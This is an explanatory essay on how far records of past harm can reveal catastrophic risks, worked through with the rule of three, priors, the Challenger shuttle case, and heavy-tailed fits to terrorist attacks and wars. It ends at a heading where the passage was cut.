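# Whether past harm data can reveal catastrophic risks from advanced technologies

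## What a harm record is and why it may not show the worst case

People usually judge how dangerous a technology is by the harm it has done so far. Regulators count deaths, insurers add up claims, and operators cite their years without an accident. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, describes past losses as the statistical foundation of disaster risk analysis. Few methods work better for everyday dangers, but this one is much less reliable for catastrophes, because a technology that could cause one may run for decades without doing so. The question is whether the fact that a technology has killed few people is evidence that it will not kill many.

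A harm record is nearly always some evidence about a technology's risk. How strong that evidence is depends on facts that a death toll leaves out, such as how heavily people have used the technology, whether deaths occur steadily or in rare bursts, and whether next year's use will resemble last year's.

### The basic terms

A *harm record* is the data on deaths, injuries, losses and incidents that a technology or type of event has caused so far. It consists of police reports and insurance claims for cars, and historians' estimates of how many people died for wars.

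A harm record means little unless we also know the *exposure*, which is how much opportunity there was for harm to occur. Analysts measure exposure in units such as flights or reactor-years (one nuclear reactor operating for one year). Ten years of daily commuting without an accident is much better evidence that a driver is safe than one week without an accident.

*Frequency* is how often harmful events happen for a given amount of exposure, and *severity* is how bad each event is. Parking scrapes are more frequent than motorway pile-ups but less severe. Two technologies can cause the same total harm with very different frequency and severity. Imagine that one technology kills a person every day for a century, about 36,500 people in all, and another kills nobody until the last day of the century, when a single accident kills the same number. Until that day, the second technology has by far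 the better record.

A *base rate* is how often a type of event has happened in a chosen class of past cases, such as the share of drivers under 25 who made an insurance claim last year. The same driver can also be counted among all drivers or among people who drive at night, and each class gives a different rate. For a new technology, the choice of class alone can determine the answer.

*Tail risk* is the risk from events far larger and rarer than the usual ones, such as a hundred-car collision in fog for a motorist or a world war for a country. In some fields, such events hardly affect the total harm. No single car crash, for example, visibly changes a large country's road deaths for the year. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total, and wars are the standard example. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties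 and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The largest, the Second World War, killed about 73 million, and removing it from the list lowers the average toll per conflict by more than 100,000 deaths. An average that depends so much on one entry is a poor guide to how large the next might be, and someone who computed it in 1938 could not have seen this problem from the average alone.

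*Stationarity* is the assumption that the process producing events stays the same over time. An insurer relies on it when setting next year's car premiums from last year's crashes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two ways the assumption can fail for harm. The worst possible event may keep getting worse, so that the next disaster could be larger than any on record. Or the worst possible event may stay the same while events almost as bad become more likely. The assumption could fail in either way for wars, but it mostly holds for road traffic, which is one reason road safety statistics are so useful.

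### Four reasons for a clean record

A technology's record may contain no catastrophe for several reasons. The risk may be negligible, or it may be real but the technology has not been in use long enough for it to show. The conditions that make a catastrophe possible may not have arisen yet, or the record may omit the relevant events. An assessor cannot tell which of these explanations is true from the absence of catastrophes alone, and more than one may be true. For example, a young technology may have had little use, and its operators may also not have disclosed close calls.

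A harm record may be empty because the risk is negligible, and this is often the correct explanation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Existential Risks* that we now know this was physically impossible. A harm record could not have shown that before the test, because it would have been empty whether or not the fear was justified. Only physics could settle the question. When a dangerous technology has a long history of use, the record can help, since billions of uneventful trials under unchanged conditions are strong evidence that the chance of disaster per trial is small. Without such a history, judging the risk requires an understanding of the mechanism that would cause the harm.

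Short exposure is a different matter, and here arithmetic helps. Many people have taken the decades since the Second World War as a sign that great wars are dying out. Cirillo and Taleb looked at the gaps between wars and found that those killing more than 5 million people came on average 93 years apart. Sixty years without one is therefore unremarkable. If such wars arrive at random and at a constant rate, which is roughly what Cirillo and Taleb found for large wars over the last five centuries, the chance that a given sixty-year stretch contains none is

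$$e^{-60/93} \approx 0.52,$$

about the odds of a coin toss. Wars killing more than half a million came about every 24 years, and for those the same sum gives 8 percent. So the same sixty years could count as decent evidence about wars of the smaller size, had there been none, while proving almost nothing about the larger. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data speak neither for nor against a real change in the danger of war. The check, then, is to compare the length of the record with the typical gap between events of the size that matters.

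Sometimes the assessor can also lengthen the record with older events. In March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 struck off north-eastern Japan. Hiroo Kanamori, an influential seismologist, had put the largest possible earthquake in the region at about 8.2, which would release about one-sixteenth as much energy. Yet as Woo notes, an earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami over all three of the main prefectures on that coast. Seismologists commonly add half a unit of magnitude to the largest earthquake on record to allow for what they have not seen. Adding half a unit to 8.2 would have given only 8.7, so the reliability of such a margin depends on the figure it is added to.

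A longer record does not help if the conditions for a catastrophe did not exist during the period it covers. In Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe*, Adam Salisbury gives the example of the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, which armies fought with swords and rifles and which could not plausibly have threatened the whole species. After 1945, a war could. Cirillo and Taleb observe that no conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of the people then alive. They also note that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected anyone in Australia, but that modern weapons and connections have removed that limit. The nineteen centuries of wars before the bomb involved no exposure to nuclear war, so including them in the denominator only makes the danger look smaller. The same reasoning applies to threshold effects, where harm stays near zero until some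 quantity passes a critical value and then rises steeply. An assessor should check which feature of the technology would have to change for the catastrophe to become possible, such as its power or the number of people who hold it, and whether that feature is changing.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, says that statistics often fall short in risk management because the sample may be too small or the system may have changed. More past data would help with a small sample, but if the system has changed, the problem is relying on data from before the change.

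Woo argues that history is only one of the ways things could have gone, and that a loss record includes the losses but leaves out the narrow escapes. In January 2013, for example, terrorists attacked a gas plant at In Amenas in Algeria, intending to set off a huge explosion. A stray bullet cut the power, and the plant shut down automatically. Insurers' files therefore list the attack as a hostage crisis, and a search for petrochemical disasters will not find it. To check for such omissions, one can ask how events get into the record, then look for those that came close to disaster but caused little or no loss.

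Such omissions probably matter less than one might fear for very large events that did happen. Cirillo and Taleb admit that their list lacks every war among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, but they find it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa have overlooked a war that killed a million or two people. Omitting near misses matters more, because they affect how surprising a disaster really was. Taleb made the term "black swan" famous, and *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) quotes a definition of it as an extreme event where "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the usual example. But in December 1994 hijackers from an Algerian terrorist group planned to fly a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower, and French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance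 that the informant might have failed at 10 percent or more, and thinks that a successful attack would have changed the rules on hijacking years before 2001. The 10 percent is Woo's own judgement and is open to dispute, but the plot certainly existed, and a table of buildings destroyed by hijacked aircraft would not have included it.

Paté-Cornell goes further and complains that industry and government have used talk of black swans as an excuse to wait for an accident before acting. That seems fair where warnings existed and nobody collected them, but less so where there were none to collect. The four explanations are useful partly because an assessor has to say which situation applies when using them.

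### Whether to wait for observed harm

This leaves open how to respond when someone describes a catastrophe that has never happened. Two intuitions conflict, and there are good reasons for both.

One view is that claims of danger should rest on observed harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), in a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote. First models are unreliable, people find the faults by using them, and later versions are safer as a result. He argued that a rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error would have stopped the steam engine. His second argument is harder to answer. The evils that could happen are endless compared with those that have happened, so proving that none of them will occur means ruling out one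 hypothetical after another, at great expense. A society that uses its resources this way has less left for coping with a disaster nobody thought of.

Another advantage of observed harm is that people who disagree about everything else can inspect it. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours. Some of the rumours are true, so excluding them slows the court, but the rule protects everyone from the biases of whoever is judging. In science, this delay can be long. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years.

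The other intuition is that for some dangers the first observation comes too late. Bostrom argues this about existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time works only if humanity can recover. People developed their habits of dealing with danger from wild animals, epidemics, car accidents and wars, all of which left survivors who could learn from them. Requiring observed harm before acting against an existential risk therefore means, in effect, never acting.

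Wildavsky's and Bostrom's positions are closer than they sound. Wildavsky's letter recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and staying flexible about the rest, and the later book, *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Bostrom's argument covers only errors that nobody recovers from. It does not show that trial and error fails for a reactor accident or a bad drug, which can do serious harm but leaves survivors who can learn from it. The two disagree mainly about how well people can identify serious dangers by thought alone. The fear of a burning atmosphere partly supports both positions. The danger was imaginary, as Wildavsky would expect of most imagined dangers, but waiting for evidence of harm would have been a reckless way to find out.

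The dispute is ongoing in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The harm record should still be consulted, but Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) argue in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that historical statistics cannot give reliable estimates for most extreme technological risks, and that engineers therefore use models of how a system might fail.

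### The order of questions

An assessor with a clean record should first ask what the catastrophe would be and how the technology would cause it. If well-tested theory rules that out, the assessment can end there. If not, the assessor should ask whether the conditions for the catastrophe existed at any time while people were keeping the record. Exposure from before those conditions existed is not evidence about the risk, so this question should be settled before asking how much exposure there has been and whether it is long compared with the expected gap between such events. The next question is whether the event, or a near miss, would have been recorded. The death count should come last, because its value as evidence depends on the other answers.

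## What a record without disasters rules out

A record without disasters can show that a risk is probably below some level, but not that it is zero. An assessor who knows the exposure can calculate that level easily. For most new technologies, it is higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a technology has the same chance $p$ of causing a disaster every time someone uses it, and that the outcome of one use does not affect the next. The chance that a single use goes safely is $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ safe uses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, one looks for the $p$ at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 percent of the time:

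$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hundred trials without the event give a limit of 3 percent, and a thousand give 0.3 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.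 The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15 percent, and the exact figure is 14 percent.

The "95 percent" that usually accompanies this limit means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below $3/n$. The one-in-twenty threshold is a convention, and a stricter threshold of one in a hundred raises the limit to about $4.6/n$.

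The limit is a worst case, not a best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds, where none has a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 percent, but the actual risk is probably much lower. They suggest estimating it as $2/(5n)$, where $n$ is the number of patients, which gives 0.4 percent.

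Treating the worst case as an estimate can backfire, because a cautious figure for a test's false alarm rate can make the disease seem less likely than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes an experimental blood-screening programme that gave about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive result, which was for Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the false alarm rate is set at the rule of three's limit, about 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had the disorder is just under 2 percent. With the paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance is about 5 percent.

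### Laplace's rule and the choice of starting point

Anyone who wants a single best figure has to start from some view of how likely disaster was before the first trial. Statisticians call this starting view a *prior*. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), treated every value of the unknown chance, from zero to one, as equally likely at the outset. On that assumption, after $n$ trials without a disaster the chance of one on the next trial is

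$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is the *rule of succession*. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, using five thousand years of history, or about 1.8 million days, to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what makes the sun rise.

Giving every value an equal chance sounds modest, but it amounts to thinking, before the first trial, that disaster was as likely as not. Few people believe that about a new vaccine or a new aircraft. A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, shows how much the starting point matters. Each one works like imaginary experience. If the prior is worth $a$ disasters in $m$ imaginary trials, then after $n$ real trials without a disaster the estimate is

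$$\frac{a}{m+n}.$$

Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen one disaster in two trials. Another standard prior, which many statisticians consider just as neutral, is equivalent to having seen half a disaster in one trial. After 24 trials without a disaster, the estimated chance of a disaster on the next trial is 1 in 26 with Laplace's prior and 1 in 50 with the other.

The imaginary trials can largely determine the result when $n$ is small but hardly affect it when $n$ is large. Winkler and colleagues compared a range of supposedly neutral priors and found that, after 10 clean trials, the upper 95 percent limit ranged from almost zero to 24 percent depending on the prior. After 167 clean trials, it ranged from almost zero to 1.8 percent. They conclude that such priors are not really neutral here, and that analysts should use priors that reflect what they actually know.

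One example is a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's rate could still be as high as 3 in 167, about twelve times the old rate. An analyst who expects the two dyes to be similar, and gives that prior belief the weight of 28 imaginary patients, gets a limit of 0.11 percent, slightly below the old dye's 0.15 percent. This seems the right approach when a similar product has been well studied. But an optimistic prior can produce almost any reassuring number, and the result will still look as if it came from the data.

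### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is a good test of these methods because people inside NASA disagreed widely about its risk before the first disaster, and the programme's final number of flights and losses is known. By January 1986 the fleet had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5 percent on the chance of loss per flight, and the exact calculation gives 11.7 percent. So the record could not rule out a loss about once in every nine flights.

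On 28 January 1986, on the fleet's 25th mission, Challenger broke up shortly after launch and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

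NASA later estimated what the risk had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied a detailed model of the shuttle, based on 30 years of flights and both accidents, to earlier versions of the vehicle. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the results as about 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for the early flights that followed. They also list predictions that analysts had made without this hindsight, including 1 in 35 from the Weatherwax analysis. The 24 clean flights are consistent with all of these figures to some degree.

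| Chance of losing the vehicle on each flight | Whose figure | Chance of 24 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax analysis | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | Hamlin, in hindsight | 8% |

The run of successes therefore barely helps to choose between the managers and the engineers. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right before the first launch should have given the managers a 56 percent chance of being right after 24 clean flights. After the loss on the 25th flight, the same person should have given the engineers a 99.9 percent chance. The one disaster outweighed all the successes many times over because it was so improbable under the managers' estimate.

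Both groups' priors could have kept them close to their original estimates. Someone who started with an estimate of about 1 in 100, and gave it the weight of 100 imaginary flights, would have moved to 1 in 124 after the 24 flights without a disaster up to January 1986. A manager who gave 1 in 100,000 the weight of 100,000 imaginary flights would have moved to 1 in 100,024.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper interview in which the shuttle programme manager John Shannon said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the exact number, but better evidence than 24 flights was available for its rough size. Feynman cites a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Excluding the first few flights of each new design, Feynman thought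 a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubles the risk per flight.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crews. A crew is a reason to take more care, but it does not show how much safer that care makes the rocket. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an early shuttle risk study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set this aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Nobody had derived these optimistic priors from data.

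The shuttle flew 135 missions and failed on two, the second being Columbia's in 2003, for a failure rate of 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 68. Two or more losses in 135 flights had a 39 percent chance of happening at the engineers' rate and about a one-in-a-million chance at the managers' rate. Two losses are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent, so the record is enough to reject the managers' figure but not to tell whether the engineers were slightly too hopeful.

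### How much exposure a small risk needs

By the rule of three, it takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure to support a claim that the risk is no higher than $p$ per trial. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out the engineers' figure, more than twice as many as the shuttles ever made, and about 300,000 to support the managers' figure.

The numbers are worse for reactors. Suppose a designer claims that a new type of reactor has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a catastrophic accident. Supporting this from experience alone would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the world's commercial reactors have accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years, during which three accidents melted a core. A fleet of 400 reactors would need 75,000 years to reach 30 million. Even if the true risk were exactly 1 in 10 million,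 the reactor would probably fail this test, because we would expect three accidents in that time and the chance of having none is only 5 percent. To be likely to pass, the reactor would have to be much safer than the designer claims.

The designer may still be right about the reactor, but such a claim has to rest on evidence other than the operating record, because a few decades without an accident add almost no support. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the risk that people might accept from AI that could threaten the species. Bostrom's point about errors that nobody survives applies here, so counting failures could never confirm that the risk is below that bound.

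### What to count as a trial

The upper limit on the risk per launch depends on which launches one counts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the Challenger disaster to show how a run of successes can make engineers complacent, and it counts the nine successful launches that Challenger itself had made. Nine successes give an upper limit of 28 percent, while the 24 made by the whole shuttle fleet give 12 percent. The fleet is the better choice because the failure began in a booster, and all the shuttles used boosters of the same design. If the failure had begun with a crack in Challenger's own frame, its nine launches would be the right count.

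The best unit for measuring risk is one over which the risk builds up fairly evenly. For the shuttle, that means flights rather than distance. According to NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts*, the fleet travelled 542 million miles and spent 1,334 days in space. Its rate of one loss per 271 million miles makes it look very safe, but Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off and Columbia during its return through the atmosphere. An extra week in orbit added nearly three million miles to the total but few of the dangers that destroyed those two vehicles.

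A large total can also include a group with very little exposure. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule of three to side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If a trial has 3,000 patients, 100 of them over 80, and none suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 1,000 for patients overall but 3 in 100 for those over 80.

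A harder problem arises when trials share a flaw, because the formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that each trial is an independent chance of disaster. Imagine 10,000 lifts with identical control software that will fail after three years of running. After the first year, the owners have 10,000 lift-years without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 per year. Two years later every lift fails. Adding another 10,000 lifts would not have helped, because the owners would still have had no experience of the software in its fourth year. Similarly, the shuttle had never launched in weather as cold as on the morning when the seals in Challenger's booster failed, so the 24 earlier flights provided far less evidence about a launch in such cold than 24 independent trials would have.

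Before putting a number into the formula, an assessor should check whether the trials differed in ways that could affect the outcome, because a thousand trials in varied conditions can be more informative than a million in the same conditions.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

Commercial flight is the standard example of a safety record that deserves trust. Price gives rough figures of 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. At that pace, airlines complete 30 million flights in ten months, enough to test a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million per flight. They make as many flights in two minutes as the space shuttle made in 30 years. If airliners had the risk that NASA's managers claimed for the shuttle, there would be about one crash a day. Airlines also fly in every season and climate, with thousands of different aircraft and crews, so a flaw that appears only in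 unusual conditions has many chances to show up.

The other requirement is that conditions stay the same. Laplace remarked that if someone changes the coin before every throw, past throws don't help predict the next one. NASA changed the shuttle several times. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. After NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80 percent. Nobody had intended this change to affect safety, but it meant that the earlier flights without disasters were evidence about a somewhat different vehicle.

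An old record can also overstate risk if the technology has since improved. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved over its first 40 or so flights, because engineers fixed each flaw after it caused trouble. The American Thor rocket failed in five of ten launches in its first year. When engineers developed the Delta rocket from it, they replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so most of Thor's unexpected problems had been fixed before Delta first flew. Engineers learn less from flights without failures. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 missions and then dropped in steps, mainly after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix.

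## Estimating large disasters from smaller ones

The rule of three uses only the number of trials and the fact that none of them ended in disaster. For many dangers, there are also records of smaller harmful events. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. These attacks follow a regular pattern, becoming steadily rarer as the death toll rises. An analyst can extend such a pattern past the largest event on record to estimate how often even larger ones should happen. Seismologists and insurers estimate rare catastrophes this way, and analysts have done the same with losses from nuclear accidents. The method assumes that small and large events come from the same process, and its estimates can be badly wrong when they do not.

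### Fitting the tail

The analyst first chooses a cutoff and sets aside every event below it. Small events are the most numerous, but they often follow a different pattern, and only the upper end of the distribution, its tail, matters for large disasters. The next step is to fit a curve to the remaining events. The simplest choice is a power law, in which the chance that an event above the cutoff $u$ is larger than $x$ is

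$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{a}.$$

The number $a$ is the *tail exponent*. If it is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if it is 2, they are a hundred times as rare. A low exponent therefore means a heavy tail. The standard estimate from $n$ events of sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$a = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(x_i/u)},$$

with a standard error of about $a/\sqrt{n}$.

A power law looks like a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so many researchers have estimated its exponent by measuring the slope. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows why this is a mistake. For a million random numbers with a true exponent of 1.5, fitting a straight line to the histogram gave 1.26, while the maximum-likelihood formula gave 1.500. That error would make events a thousand times the minimum size seem five times as common as they are.

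A more general choice is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough cutoff come close to this one family of curves. The chance that an event exceeds the cutoff by more than $w$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the *shape parameter*. When $\xi$ is positive, the largest events follow a power law with exponent $1/\xi$. When it is zero, the tail is much thinner, and when it is negative there is a maximum size. Thanks to the theorem, an analyst can study large events without knowing how small ones behave, but it does not specify how high the cutoff has to be. A low cutoff lets in events that follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves too few events to fit.

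The last steps are to extend the curve to the size of interest and report the uncertainty. Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty by refitting the curve to many random variations of the record. They should also try more than one type of curve, because several may fit the known events equally well but give different estimates for larger ones.

### When the average is infinite

The distribution has a finite mean only if the shape parameter $\xi$ is below 1 (a tail exponent above 1), and a finite variance only if $\xi$ is below 1/2 (a tail exponent above 2). If the mean is infinite, the average of the record never settles on a value, because ever larger events occur often enough to keep pulling it up. If only the variance is infinite, the average eventually settles, but one event can still shift it a long way, and the usual margins of error do not apply.

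*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates a power-law distribution using Americans' heights. If heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might well conclude that giants did not exist.

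Real disasters can do only finite harm, so an infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve. In practice, it means that the average depends mostly on the size of the largest possible event, which is usually impossible to determine from a record of past events.

### The hidden part of the average

Even when the mean is finite, much of it may come from events larger than any so far. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much. For a power law with minimum size $u$ and a largest recorded event of size $K$, the share of the true mean that comes from events larger than $K$ is

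$$\left(\frac{K}{u}\right)^{1-a}.$$

Suppose that the exponent $a$ is 1.2 and that there have been 100 events. The largest of $n$ events is typically about $n^{1/a}$ times the minimum, or about 46 times in this case. Events larger than that contribute $46^{-0.2}$, or about 46 percent, of the mean. (The matching figures are a coincidence.) So even an accurate record of 100 events typically leaves out almost half of the expected harm.

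More data helps only slowly when the exponent is close to 1:

| Tail exponent | Share of the mean above the largest of 100 events | Share above the largest of 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

The average from such a record is usually below the true one. In Taleb's simulations with an exponent of 1.25 and 1,000 events, this happened about 80 percent of the time. Occasionally a record includes a gigantic event and its average comes out far too high, which balances the many cases where it is too low.

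If events are independent and the process stays the same, the chance that the next event after the first 100 will break the record is 1 in 101 for any continuous distribution, regardless of its tail. The tail affects how far a new record exceeds the old one. With a tail exponent of 1.2, a new record is on average six times the old one. For human heights, the difference would be a centimetre or two.

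### Large terrorist attacks

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, according to the database that Clauset and Woodard used. The next largest event in the database, a set of truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. To test whether the New York attack was an outlier, they removed it from the data and calculated how likely an attack of that size was, given the other attacks.

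A rough version of the calculation is short. Of the deadly attacks, 994 killed at least ten people, and these follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.4. (The paper gives 2.4, because it uses a different convention in which the exponent is one higher.) The chance that one of them kills at least 2,749 people is

$$\left(\frac{10}{2749}\right)^{1.4} \approx 0.00038,$$

or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 32 percent.

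For the full version, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, each as long as the original, and fitted a curve to each. With the cutoff fixed at ten deaths, a power law gave a 30 percent chance of at least one such attack in the forty years. With the best-fitting cutoff for each sample, it gave 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67 percent. Two curves with thinner tails gave lower estimates: 19 percent for a stretched exponential and 11 percent for a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Clauset and Woodard could not determine from statistical tests which of the three types fitted best.

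All of these figures are too large for the attack to count as a freak event. An analyst could have reached much the same view beforehand. Using only events before 1998, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 47.5 percent chance of an attack this large over a period of the same length. That figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because until 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, whose sizes tend to follow a heavier-tailed distribution. Still, the sizes of earlier attacks already implied a substantial risk, even though the largest were far smaller than the attack on New York.

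The results vary more for smaller groups of attacks. For rich countries alone, the estimated chance was 3 percent with a cutoff chosen by computer and 22.5 percent with a cutoff fixed at ten deaths. The large attacks in those countries did not follow the pattern of the small ones, so including the small ones made the tail look too thin.

Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of at least one attack of this size anywhere in the world from 2012 to 2021, under three scenarios for the number of deadly attacks.

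| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (as in 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No single attack in those ten years killed as many people as the one on New York. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, which killed up to about 1,700. The group's campaign against the Yazidis around Sinjar two months later led to perhaps 3,000 deaths, but these people died in many separate massacres and from hunger and thirst on a mountain. The forecast depends on whether an event is defined to include all of these deaths.

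If it does not count, the outcome fits the middle scenario well, since a decade without such an attack was more likely than not under all three curves. But the decade was probably worse than that scenario assumed. The Global Terrorism Database, a separate count, lists several times as many attacks in 2014 as in 2007, though its compilers changed how they collected data in between. In the pessimistic scenario, a decade without such an attack had a 36 percent chance under the log-normal and only 6 percent under the power law. The outcome is therefore some evidence for a thinner tail or for better prevention, but one decade is too little data to tell which. The forecasts also depended more on the number of future attacks than on the choice of curve, and that number could not be predicted from the sizes of past attacks.

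### The average war

The tail is even heavier for wars. Cirillo and Taleb set their cutoff at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 of their 565 conflicts. They estimated a shape parameter of 1.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.67. With that exponent, about one in five wars that exceed any given large death toll also exceed ten times that toll, and the mean death toll is infinite.

A war cannot kill more people than there are, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If $H$ is the world's population and $L$ the cutoff, they replace a death toll $Y$ with

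$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right).$$

With a population of 7.2 billion, this rescaling raises a toll of 73 million only to 73.4 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity becomes 5 billion, and the toll of one that killed everyone becomes infinite. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the rescaled figures, which have no upper limit, and convert the result back into real deaths. They call the resulting average the *shadow mean*.

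To compare wars across centuries, they also rescaled each toll to today's population. On this scale, wars with more than 145,000 deaths averaged 17.7 million, but the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other cutoffs, the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average.

Historians disagree widely about old death tolls. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, supposedly killed 13 million people, but the real number could be a tenth of that. Such errors have little effect on the shape parameter because the estimate depends mainly on the logarithms of the tolls. In the simple power-law formula, dividing one of 331 tolls by ten changes the shape by less than 0.01. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the shape stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of cases.

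The shadow mean is good evidence that the recorded average is too low, but much weaker evidence of how large the true average is. Its excess over the recorded average comes from wars larger than any in the data. The fitted values imply that about one in 440 wars above the cutoff would kill more than half of humanity, a far larger share than any war on the list did. The curve may be accurate for wars that large, but the evidence for it comes from much smaller ones.

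### Whether war has declined

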